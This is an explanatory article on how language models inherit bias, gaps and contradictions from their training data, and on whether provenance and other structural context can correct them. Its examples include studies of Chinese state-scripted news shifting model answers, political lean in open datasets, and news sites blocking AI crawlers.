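# How AI models inherit bias, gaps and contradictions from training data, and whether structural context can correct them

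## What a model takes from its training data, and what structural context means

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that assign probabilities to text. Given the start of a passage, a model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. It writes by picking one, adding it to the passage and computing again. The model acquires these probabilities mainly in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by learning to predict the next token throughout a huge collection of documents.

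Those documents contain errors, biases and contradictions, and they leave a great deal out. Some of these flaws reappear in what the model writes, an effect called inheritance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists errors copied from the training text among the causes of false answers. One kind of remedy adds information about the data: where a document came from, which other document it copied, and which claims cannot both be true. Such information can make a model's answers consistent without making them true, so any test of it has to measure consistency and truth separately.

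### Why training rewards matching the data

Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, gives the standard definition. A language, for this purpose, is a probability distribution over strings of words, and a language model is a second distribution that developers build to approximate the first. The closer the approximation, the better the model. Since nobody can observe the true distribution of a language, developers score the model on a very large sample of real text, with a measure called cross-entropy:

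L = average of −log(probability the model gave to the text that actually occurred)

Training adjusts the model to make L small. A model pays heavily when it gives a low probability to something that does occur.

Suppose that 100 documents mention the year in which a certain bridge opened. Seventy give 1931, thirty give 1932, and nothing else in the wording helps to predict which year comes next. If the model gives 1931 the probability q and 1932 the rest, its average loss is

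L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which is at q = 0.7, and there it is 0.61. An even split gives a loss of 0.69, and putting 90 percent on 1931 gives 0.76. The formula does not include the true date. If the bridge in fact opened in 1932, a model that put 90 percent on 1932 would be nearly right but would have a loss of 1.64, far worse than a model that reproduced the 70/30 split. Reproducing the split is an example of frequency matching, which means giving each answer the probability with which it occurs in the training data, with no preference for the true one.

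Real models come close to this in at least one controlled test. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued the pretraining of four small models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had a second biography that named a different university or employer. When prompted to complete the disputed fact, GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the other three models were just as evenly divided. Versions trained on only one biography per person gave its answer a probability of 0.60 to 0.66. The more probable answer often changed with the wording of the prompt. Across five phrasings, each answer ranked higher at least once for about half of the people in GPT-2 XL and about two thirds in the other models. The test covers only an even split, so it supports the principle but does not show that a 70/30 mix in the data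 would produce a 70/30 split in the answers.

There is also a general reason to expect something like this. If a model is 70 percent confident on a set of questions but the data supports its answers only 60 percent of the time, lowering its confidence there would reduce the loss, so a training process that seeks the lowest loss should make that change. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument for whole answers as well as single tokens. In its experiments, models fresh from pretraining were well calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence, meaning that their confidence matched how often they were right. But training pushes a model towards agreement with the text, so its confidence tracks the truth only where the text is mostly true. A model calibrated to the hundred bridge documents is 70 percent sure of 1931 whether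 or not that date is correct.

Frequency matching describes pretraining better than it describes a finished chatbot. Given a 70/30 split in favour of 1931, a program that always outputs the most likely answer will say 1931 every time. Training after pretraining also changes the probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues found that tuning a model to follow instructions damages its calibration, and so does having it reason step by step before it answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built eleven training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0 to 100 percent of the examples, and trained three models further on each. When the models answered directly, they favoured the majority view more strongly than the training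 set did, both in their top answers and in their full probabilities. When they reasoned first, their answers stayed close to the mix in the training set. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured another departure from frequency matching, a modest preference for correct answers under some conditions.

Some documents also affect a model more than others. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a model is more likely to recall a fact the more often it occurs in the training text. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models forget some facts they have seen more than a thousand times and learn some they have seen fewer than ten, so frequency strongly influences what a model learns but is not the only factor.

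### Bias, omission and contradiction

Data bias is a systematic difference between the data and the truth, or between how the data treats groups or views and how a stated standard would treat them. In Resnik's example, the word *nurse* occurs in English text far more often near *hospital* than near *theater*, and far more often in sentences with *she* or *her*. The link with hospitals comes from the word's meaning, while the link with women comes from who currently holds the job and from old ideas about women's work. Both links help predict text, so training rewards a model for learning both, and word counts do not show which is acceptable. Deciding that requires a stated standard, because even if the pronouns reflect the workforce quite accurately, as they may, it would still be wrong to assume that a woman at a party is a nurse.

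Omission means that facts, sources or people relevant to the task are missing from the data. If the bridge closed for repairs in 1950 and none of the hundred documents mentions it, the model can't learn about the closure from them, but it may well supply a year anyway. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model fresh from pretraining should give false answers at a rate of at least roughly the share of those facts that occur exactly once in its data. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of items seen once in a sample to estimate the probability that the next item would be new. A model therefore tends to fill a gap in its data with a plausible guess, and the answer doesn't show the reader that anything was missing.

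A contradiction is a set of two or more claims, such as the two dates for the bridge, that cannot all be true of the same thing at the same time. Many apparent contradictions are about different things or different times. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that one George Washington was the first president of the United States and another, born in 1907, played the jazz trombone. Two different names for the head of Amazon's cloud business can both be right, for different years. Real contradictions are still common. The survey cites a study in which Google searches returned conflicting evidence for a quarter of unambiguous factual questions.

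Some of these flaws are easier to find than others. Anyone who compares the documents that say 1931 with those that say 1932 can see that some are wrong, without knowing anything about the bridge. If all one hundred had given 1931 and been wrong, comparing them would not expose the mistake. Nor would it expose a slant that all the sources share. A slant that only some sources share is easier to catch, since a reader can compare one newspaper with another, but even then much of it lies in what the writers chose to include. In a set of 300 annotated news articles that Liu and Roth describe, bias through the selection and arrangement of information was more common than bias through loaded words. Turing's method can estimate the size of a gap in the data, but it doesn't identify what is missing.

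Checks for internal agreement will therefore catch contradictions but miss most other problems. They can also do harm, because a developer who deletes the minority date to make the bridge documents agree removes the only visible sign that something is wrong.

### What structural context adds

The count of 70 to 30 cannot settle when the bridge opened, but information about the documents might. Structural context is added information about how pieces of data relate to one another, to their sources or to the process that recorded them. It comes in five main forms.

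| Form | What it adds | What it might reveal about the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels | The origin of each document | The 1932 date comes from the city engineer's records, the 1931 date from travel sites |
| Copying relations | Which source took its material from which | Sixty-six of the 70 documents for 1931 are one guidebook and its copies |
| Logical constraints | Rules about which claims can hold together | A bridge first opens only once, so at least one date is wrong |
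| Knowledge graph | Facts as entities joined by named relations | The bridge carries a railway line, which has an opening date of its own |
| Causal model | How events gave rise to the records | The ledger behind the 1932 date lists final payments, which came a year after the opening |

Source labels and copying relations are both part of provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and how it was passed on. A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (bridge, opening year, 1931). This format makes claims easy to compare, because a program can search for any bridge with two opening years. Marking those two years as a contradiction requires a constraint, a rule that each bridge has only one opening year. A causal model states what influences what, often as a diagram of arrows. It helps an analyst ask what a record measures, as when a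 hospital's cost figures are used to measure how ill its patients are.

The dates in the bridge examples differ on purpose. Structural context is more data, and it can also be wrong or incomplete. For example, a label may name the wrong source, and a graph's date may come from the same guidebook.

Developers can add structure before training, during training or when the model answers, and the stage they choose affects what changes. Before training, they can remove copies, give some sources more weight or correct the records, which changes the frequencies in the data. Counting the guidebook and its copies once leaves five accounts for 1931 and thirty for 1932, so the best prediction gives 1931 a probability of about 14 percent instead of 70 percent.

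During training, developers can put the name of the source at the start of each document so the model can learn one set of frequencies for the engineer's office and another for travel sites. They can also add a penalty for answers that break a logical rule. When the model answers, a program can fetch documents or facts and supply them with the question, which is called retrieval. A program can also compare several of the model's answers and reject those that contradict each other.

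Context supplied with a question does not change the probabilities the model learned in training, and it can introduce new conflicts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts within what the model has learned, conflicts between what it has learned and the supplied text, and conflicts among the supplied texts.

### Finding a conflict, settling it, and being right

Detection means identifying that claims conflict, resolution means choosing between them, and correction means making the output true. A system can detect a conflict without resolving it, or resolve it and still produce false output.

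Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, show a gap between detecting a conflict and resolving it. They assembled 5,781 cases in which the texts supplied to a model conflict. They then trained a simple classifier to tell conflicting texts from consistent ones using two models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For most kinds of conflict, the classifier scored above 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activations therefore usually contained information about whether the texts conflicted, but the classifier's success does not prove that the model uses that information.

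The models were much worse at choosing the right answer. The best of the seven scored 68 percent when claims differed over time, 61.5 percent when one text was misinformation, and 44 percent when the conflict lay in a chain of reasoning. Part of the problem was that the models relied too much on whichever text came first. They date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

A user may never learn that there was a conflict. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which models searched passages containing two incompatible answers. With passages of about 1,000 words, nearly every reply gave only one answer. The prompt had asked for only a name, which encourages single answers, but the models still didn't mention most of the contradictions when the researchers removed that instruction.

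Resolving a contradiction makes a model's answers consistent, but it corrects them only if the model settles on the true answer. In the bridge example, a model that draws its answer from the 70/30 split will give the same date twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent. Making it always give the likelier date, 1931, raises agreement to 100 percent. If 1931 is right, accuracy rises from 70 percent to 100. If 1932 is right, accuracy falls from 30 percent to zero, even though the model now looks more reliable. Consistency is therefore much weaker evidence about accuracy than inconsistency, which proves that at least one answer is wrong.

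Language models can give the same wrong answer each time they try a question. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these repeated errors stayed as common or became more common as models grew, while errors that varied between attempts became much rarer. All four types of error detector in the study had trouble detecting the repeated errors.

A model can also answer a question correctly but fail when it is reworded. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and reworded each in four ways, using devices such as double negation. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 percent of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 60.3 percent of them. With more reasoning effort, it got all five right for 85.4 percent, while its accuracy on the original questions fell slightly to 96.0 percent.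 This measure of consistency requires correct answers, so a model that was wrong in the same way on all five versions would fail. Many other consistency checks have no answer key and would let that model pass.

### Judging whether structure helped

Any attempt to repair a model with structural context therefore raises four questions. The first is whether the data had a slant, a gap, a contradiction or some mixture of these. The second is how the outputs showed it. A resemblance between data and output is weak evidence of inheritance, because later training could have produced the same pattern. Stronger evidence comes from tracing an answer back to particular documents, or from changing the data and checking whether the answers change, as Liu and colleagues did with their eleven mixes. The third and fourth questions are what structure the researchers added and at what point they added it.

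The last question is whether errors fell when researchers measured them against evidence independent of both the training data and the added structure. They could check the bridge's date against a dated photograph of the opening ceremony, but not against a knowledge graph that took the date from the same hundred documents. Questions of opinion have no true answer to check against, so researchers need to state a standard in advance, such as equal agreement with two groups of survey respondents.

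## State-scripted news and pro-government answers

Chinese newspapers regularly print articles that follow scripts written by the central government. Researchers can trace the wording of these articles, which lets them follow a slant from its source into a model's answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models*. Two studies searched training data for the state's wording, one changed a small model's training data, and three compared commercial models' answers in different languages. The researchers conclude that state media control already makes some of these answers more favourable to governments, including governments with no power over the companies that build the models.

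The training data is both slanted and incomplete, because a state that scripts the news usually censors it too. The text that stays online therefore has more praise of the government and less criticism than people would otherwise have written. The studies measured how favourable the models' answers were to the government, but did not check whether the answers were true.

### State wording in the training data

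The first study used two collections of what the researchers call state-coordinated media. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had linked to government scripts. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that carries approved news and teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The researchers compared both with the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from a large public archive of web pages.

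The researchers broke each document into overlapping runs of five words and scored pairs of documents from 0 to 1 by how similar their runs were. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. To check this threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs and judged whether one text had copied from the other or both had copied from a third. For pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant found copying in 86 percent and the other in 95 percent.

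About 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. For documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the rate was between about 3 and 24 percent, depending on the keyword, while documents about soccer or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. The average therefore understates how much of a model's training text about Chinese politics contains the state's wording. In the same test with the text of Chinese Wikipedia, a collection of similar size, only 0.13 percent of CulturaX matched.

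Only 12.2 percent of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news domain, though that was higher than the 7.64 percent share among all the Chinese documents. The ten domains with the most matches included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Most matching pages shared passages with the state's articles rather than reprinting them, and often mixed several kinds of content. The researchers think the main reason for the matches is that standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet.

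This makes the text hard to remove. A developer who blocked every known government and news domain would miss about 88 percent of the matching documents. The block would also mostly remove other documents, since the published shares imply that only about one blocked document in 38 would contain matching text. The list of domains was probably incomplete, so the true share from official sites may be higher than 12 percent, but a longer list would not easily close so wide a gap. Labelling each page with its web address would have the same weakness, because the label on the biotechnology company's page would name the company rather than the text's original source. CulturaX's makers had already removed duplicates, but passages shared between otherwise different pages remained, so a developer would need software that detects copied passages. Someone who wanted to plant text deliberately could exploit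 this difficulty. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public discussion areas on other people's websites as a possible route into pretraining data.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested for the same wording indirectly. Models memorize a small part of their training data, especially text that occurs many times. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated documents from the rest of CulturaX, and 1,000 that were typical of the rest. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorized if the model's continuation nearly matched the original. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases.

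The state phrases were harder to guess than the ordinary ones. In CulturaX, only 6 percent of the state openings had a single continuation, compared with 44 percent of the ordinary openings. The models' correct completions are therefore good evidence that they trained on the state wording, but can't show how much of it was in the training data or whether it affected the opinions the models express.

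### Changing what a model reads

The third study is the only one in which the researchers changed the training data, so it can test for a causal effect. They continued pretraining three separate copies of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model originally trained on little Chinese. The first copy received scripted news. The second received unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. The third received general Chinese web text from CulturaX, with documents resembling the state-coordinated collections removed. The researchers then gave all three the same short training in following instructions, mostly in English.

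The researchers tested each version at ten points during training, up to 64,000 examples, by asking it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a Llama 2 model that had received only the instruction training, and picked the one that reflected better on China. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o would pick each version's answers about half the time. After 6,400 examples of scripted news, it picked the model's answers almost 80 percent of the time. All three kinds of text made answers more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by unscripted state media and then web text.

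The three versions started from the same model and had the same later training, so the differences between them come from the text the researchers chose. The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative, because both cover similar subjects under the same government. It suggests that the state's own wording has an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general.

When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web text answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the version trained on scripted news described China as a democracy. Other answers fit this pattern less well. The web-text version gave a wholly positive answer about whether local elections in China are fair, while the unscripted-news version listed several problems. The average over all the questions is better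 evidence than any single answer. The percentages show how often an answer became more favourable, but not by how much.

The results held up when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, but the size of the effect depends on the set-up. It shrank when they translated the instruction training into Chinese. They also added the state's text at the end of pretraining, and models tend to be influenced most by what they have seen recently. In a commercial model, the same text would be mixed with far more Chinese writing from other sources. The experiment therefore shows that scripted news can make a model more favourable to the Chinese government, but not how much it has changed ChatGPT or Claude.

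### Why the language of the question matters

A model's predictions depend on the text so far, so it draws more heavily on what it learned from text in the question's language. In the Llama experiment, training on scripted news, which is in simplified Chinese, had its largest effect on answers in simplified Chinese. Among the other languages tested, the effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and smaller in Korean, matching the order of how many tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. Answers in English also changed, but less.

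This let the researchers examine commercial models whose training they could not alter. Asking one model the same question in two languages would keep the company and model constant but change which part of the training data mattered most.

In the fourth study, researchers put political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer came from which prompt, picked the answer in each pair that was more positive about its subject. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language prompt 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China, and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, for questions about other subjects.

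The researchers then used language models as judges, which let them cover four models and 828 questions about six countries. On China, the judges rated the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable in 72.6 percent of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for the larger GPT-4o. For Anthropic's models, the figures were 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. Using a sample of human ratings to correct for the judges' errors made little difference. Several models also gave answers more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese.

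Researchers' questions can be artificial, so the fifth study used 952 real ones that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party, taken from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The gap between the languages appeared again. The researchers estimate that only about 1.7 percent of the Chinese-language conversations in the ChatGPT collection were about Chinese politics. In a hand-checked sample of those, about 30 percent of users wanted information or an opinion, and nearly half wanted the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay, so some of the slanted text may reach readers who never used the chatbot.

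The sixth study looked beyond China, at 37 countries where at least 70 percent of the national language's speakers live. Danish text, for example, comes mostly from Denmark, so Danish media should strongly influence what a model learns about Danish politics in Danish. The researchers asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, once in the national language and once in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its own language favoured those in power. In the countries with the freest media, the answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the national language was slightly more critical.

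### Other explanations for the gap

None of these three audits can identify the cause of the gap, because none of them varied the training data. Asking in Chinese brings in every difference between Chinese and English text, not only state media. For example, people may write more warmly about their own country without any government telling them to.

The Llama experiment gives this explanation some support, since even general web text made the model more favourable to China. But scripted news had a larger effect, and national pride does not easily explain why the gap between languages depends on press freedom. If pride alone explained the gap, answers in Danish and Swedish should also favour Denmark and Sweden. When the researchers asked about the United States in each of the 37 countries' languages, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared, so the languages of less free countries do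 not simply produce more favourable answers about everything. China was a partial exception, since answers about it were somewhat more favourable in the languages of countries with less press freedom than in English.

The two influences are hard to separate completely. Ordinary Chinese web text is written under censorship, so the version of Llama trained on it is not free from state influence. Some of what looks like national pride may result from missing criticism.

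English might also be an unusual baseline, if writers in English are especially critical of certain governments. Using Spanish or Chinese as the baseline gave similar results, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. The pattern also held when the researchers had each pair judged in both languages, to check whether translation distorted the ratings.

Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Companies may do more of their later training in English, which could make English answers more cautious or balanced than answers in other languages. Press freedom also tends to go with wealth and with the amount of independent writing online. Only six of the 37 countries fall into the index's worst category. The sixth study found similar results with five other measures of censorship and media freedom, so the finding does not depend on one index, but this does not separate the effect of media control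 from the effects of other factors that accompany it.

Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. That is a reasonable reading, though the evidence is stronger for some steps of the argument than for others. It is well established that the state's wording appears in open training data and that it can shift a small model. No one knows how much of the gap in commercial models it accounts for, because no one has a version of those models trained without it. The researchers add that their two collections capture only some of the state's direct intervention and almost none of its indirect effects, so 1.64 percent is probably too low.

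The gap between languages is a symptom of powerful institutions' influence on the training data. A company could remove the gap by translating every question into English before the model answers, but the researchers warn that this would leave the influence in place and make it harder to see.

### What newer models do

The project's website repeats much of the original audit work with newer models, from 2025 and 2026. Its *Model Audit* page covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English about Chinese leaders and institutions. The results are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the new audit uses a panel of six judges and leaves out questions that a model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro each refused more than a fifth of the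 questions.

DeepSeek V4 Pro strongly favours China in both Chinese and English, with only a small gap between the two. Its Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones in only 59 percent of comparisons, but the English answers are already strongly favourable and describe the legal system as fundamentally fair. In a separate comparison between models, it was the most favourable to China in both languages. A test that looked only for disagreement between languages would miss this slant and rate it as one of the better models.

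The newer models also complete more of the state's phrases from memory, according to *Memorization Evidence*. Part of the increase may come from changes in the test. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to four times as much as the older ones. For both groups, the scoring looked for a match anywhere in the reply, so the older models' shorter replies had fewer chances of a match.

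Good Authority, a political science website, reports an audit of GPT-5.5 in 38 countries in which answers in the national language again favoured those in power more where the media were less free. Refusals make some other models harder to assess. *Cross-National Audit* reports a refusal rate of 2.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 33.6 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Political slant in open training data

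With state media, one institution supplies much of the slanted wording. Training data can also lean politically without a central source, and two studies have compared that lean with models' political positions.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' views on 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, with relevant documents from five open training collections and with a survey of the American public. Each model was asked for its view 30 times per case, and a language model rated how strongly each document supported the court's decision. The answers from two versions of OLMo, a model whose training data is public, had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with that data, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no linear relationship. Most models' answers showed no significant correlation with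 public opinion.

The survey comparison helps rule out the idea that models simply reflect what Americans think, but not for every model. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with a collection close to its training data and 0.48 with the views of Democrats, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied whole collections instead of particular court cases. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six datasets and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They also measured documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, and compared these with the models' responses to 239 statements from European voting guides.

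| Training data | Stage of training | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| SFT mix | Training OLMo 3 on example answers | 6.28 | 0.96 |
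| DPO mix | Training OLMo 3 on preferred answers | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Political documents were a small share of every dataset, averaging 5.4 percent of the pretraining data and about 2.5 percent of the data for later training. The later data leaned further left, but OLMo 3 already leaned left before that stage. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. Whether the imbalance counts as bias depends on the standard. Ceron and colleagues argue that developers should disclose what their data contains, and do not propose equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents as a remedy.

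The high correlations are weaker evidence of inheritance than they look, because each rests on only eight policy issues. The four pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their positions, so a model's positions would probably correlate almost as well with a dataset it had not trained on as with its own. Xu and colleagues' results have a similar weakness, since most of their models correlated with several of the collections, including some that were not used to train them.

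The two studies also disagree about later training. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the models' views and the data from that stage, while the correlations for OLMo 3 in the table are very high. The studies used different questions and different versions of the models, and neither experimentally changed the data. Experiments that do, such as the one by Liu and colleagues with eleven mixes of survey answers, provide better causal evidence on political opinions.

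## Missing publishers and thinly recorded languages

Missing text can also slant training data. If one kind of publisher withdraws its text, the remaining publishers supply a larger share of the data, even if they write nothing new. One common way to withdraw is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may and may not fetch.

### Which news sites turn AI crawlers away

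Website owners have used robots.txt files since 1994. Each rule names a crawler and the addresses it should not visit, so a newspaper can admit Google's search crawler and exclude GPTBot, which collects text for OpenAI. The rules are requests, and a crawler's operator can ignore them.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, selected using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades outlets for accuracy and bias. The study looked for rules against any of 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones and 9.1 percent of the misinformation ones blocked at least one AI crawler from the whole site. If working sites without a valid file count as open, the shares are about 58 and 7 percent. The share of reputable sites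 with such a rule rose from 23 percent in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, to 50 percent by January 2024.

A site that blocks one crawler may still allow the other 62. CCBot, which collects pages for the public archive Common Crawl, is the most important crawler for open training datasets. In May 2025, 48 percent of the reputable sites blocked CCBot, compared with 3 percent of the misinformation sites.

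Sites can also refuse a crawler's requests outright, and the two groups differ less in how often they do this. When the researchers requested pages under the name of Anthropic's crawler ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group appeared to refuse. Under another Anthropic name, 18 percent of the reputable sites and 10 percent of the misinformation sites appeared to refuse. The difference in what crawlers can reach is therefore probably smaller than the difference in the sites' written rules.

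The study also doesn't show what any model trained on, since the researchers didn't check how the crawlers behaved or what the training sets contained. Some crawlers ignore the rules. The company TollBit estimates that 30 percent of AI bots' scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 broke explicit rules, according to Digiday. Companies also disagree about what the rules cover. PPC Land reports that OpenAI says they may not apply when ChatGPT opens a page to answer a user's question, while Anthropic says all three of its bots follow them.

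Some publishers license their text to AI companies. Pages collected before a site introduced a block stay in older crawls, though developers can remove them. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports that the model's developers applied current blocks to text from earlier years and lost more English text than text in other languages.

An opt-out from AI training does not always reflect the publisher's own decision. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million sites in five Central European countries and found that between 0.7 and 3.8 percent opted out. On the Czech and Slovak lists, default settings chosen by web-shop platforms and hosting companies produced more than 70 percent of the opt-outs. The gaps in training data therefore depend partly on which software a country's businesses use.

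Lawenda's lists came from Common Crawl, which cannot record sites that block its crawler. A random sample from the Slovak domain registry showed that the lists had missed about a third of Slovakia's opt-outs. Researchers who rely only on a crawl will therefore tend to underestimate how much is missing from it.

### State media in web crawls

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how the mix of state media in training data has changed in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. State media are outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, from the BBC to Russia's RT. The researchers searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training datasets made from Common Crawl, for pages from these outlets. The resulting collection, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages.

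The labels come from State Media Monitor, a database that assigns each outlet one of seven levels based on its funding, ownership and editorial control. Li and colleagues called the three most controlled levels "controlled" and the other four "independent". The labels describe who can direct an outlet's journalism, not how accurate its articles are.

In the English crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. Most of the rise came in two steps. In 2016, controlled pages more than doubled while independent pages held steady. Then the controlled share rose from 66 percent in mid-2023 to about 80 percent a year later and 93 percent by mid-2025, as independent pages fell to a fraction of their earlier number and controlled pages changed far less. If a crawl with 70 controlled pages and 30 independent ones loses 25 of the independent pages,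 the controlled share rises from 70 to 93 percent without any government publishing more.

Li and colleagues attribute the second step to independent outlets opting out of crawling. They infer this from page counts and did not check each outlet's robots.txt file, and changes in how Common Crawl selects pages may also have contributed. The timing fits their explanation, since the study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the share of reputable news sites blocking CCBot rose from 5 percent in September 2023 to 41 percent in May 2024. More than 80 percent of the independent pages come from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and Ireland, so a few large broadcasters could account for much of the fall.

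The exact percentages depend on the labels. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, although an outlet's independence can change. The US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, moved from independent to controlled in 2025, which reclassified millions of older pages. The controlled share also rises with the 2022 labels, from 33 to 82 percent, so the trend does not depend on the relabelling.

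State media are still a very small part of English web text. Their share of pages was 0.36 percent in 2013, about 0.6 percent in early 2017 and 0.19 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues suggest that it fell because the rest of the web grew and news publishers opted out. Combined with the shares above, these figures imply that controlled outlets supplied about 0.14 percent of English pages in 2013 and 0.18 percent in 2025, while independent state outlets fell from about 0.22 percent to 0.01 percent. The main change since 2013 is that public broadcasters have nearly disappeared from these pages. The audit leaves out privately owned newspapers, so it cannot show how the balance of news as a whole has changed.

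### Languages with little text

In a language with few web pages, a handful of outlets can supply much of the text. Li and colleagues calculated the share of each language's pages in FineWeb-2 that came from state media.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | From state media | Of those, from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
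| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 222,000 | 6.4% | 0% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Some outlets have no label, so the true shares of government-controlled media in Uyghur and Belarusian may be higher. Independent public broadcasters supply the state media pages in Norwegian Nynorsk and Scottish Gaelic, so a high share of state media does not always mean government control. A high share still leaves a language dependent on very few newsrooms. If the broadcaster behind much of the Gaelic text blocked crawlers, few other sources could replace it.

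The figures for Russian and Chinese look small partly because the researchers counted pages by web address. That method misses state wording on other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of it. It also measures only how much state text is present. Evidence that such text changes a model's answers comes from experiments with scripted news, like those by Waight and colleagues.

### Retrieval from a one-sided pool

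Supplying documents with a question may not fix gaps in training data, because the documents come from the same web. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. They asked four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which country each territory belongs to, both in English and in the languages of the countries that claim the territory.

In one setup, the program fetched articles only from the state media of the country whose language the question was in, to imitate a language in which one government's outlets dominate. In the other, it searched the state media of all the claimants together. The researchers ran each setup twice, once with the outlets' English articles, aimed mostly at foreigners, and once with articles in their national languages.

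Retrieving from one country's media moved the answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English. The researchers measured this slant by comparing how often answers agreed with Wikipedia in the language of the country controlling the territory and in the other claimants' languages. With English articles from a single country, Llama and one other model agreed with the controlling country's language edition more than twice as often as with the other claimants' editions. The English articles may have been more partisan, or the models may give more weight to English text, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

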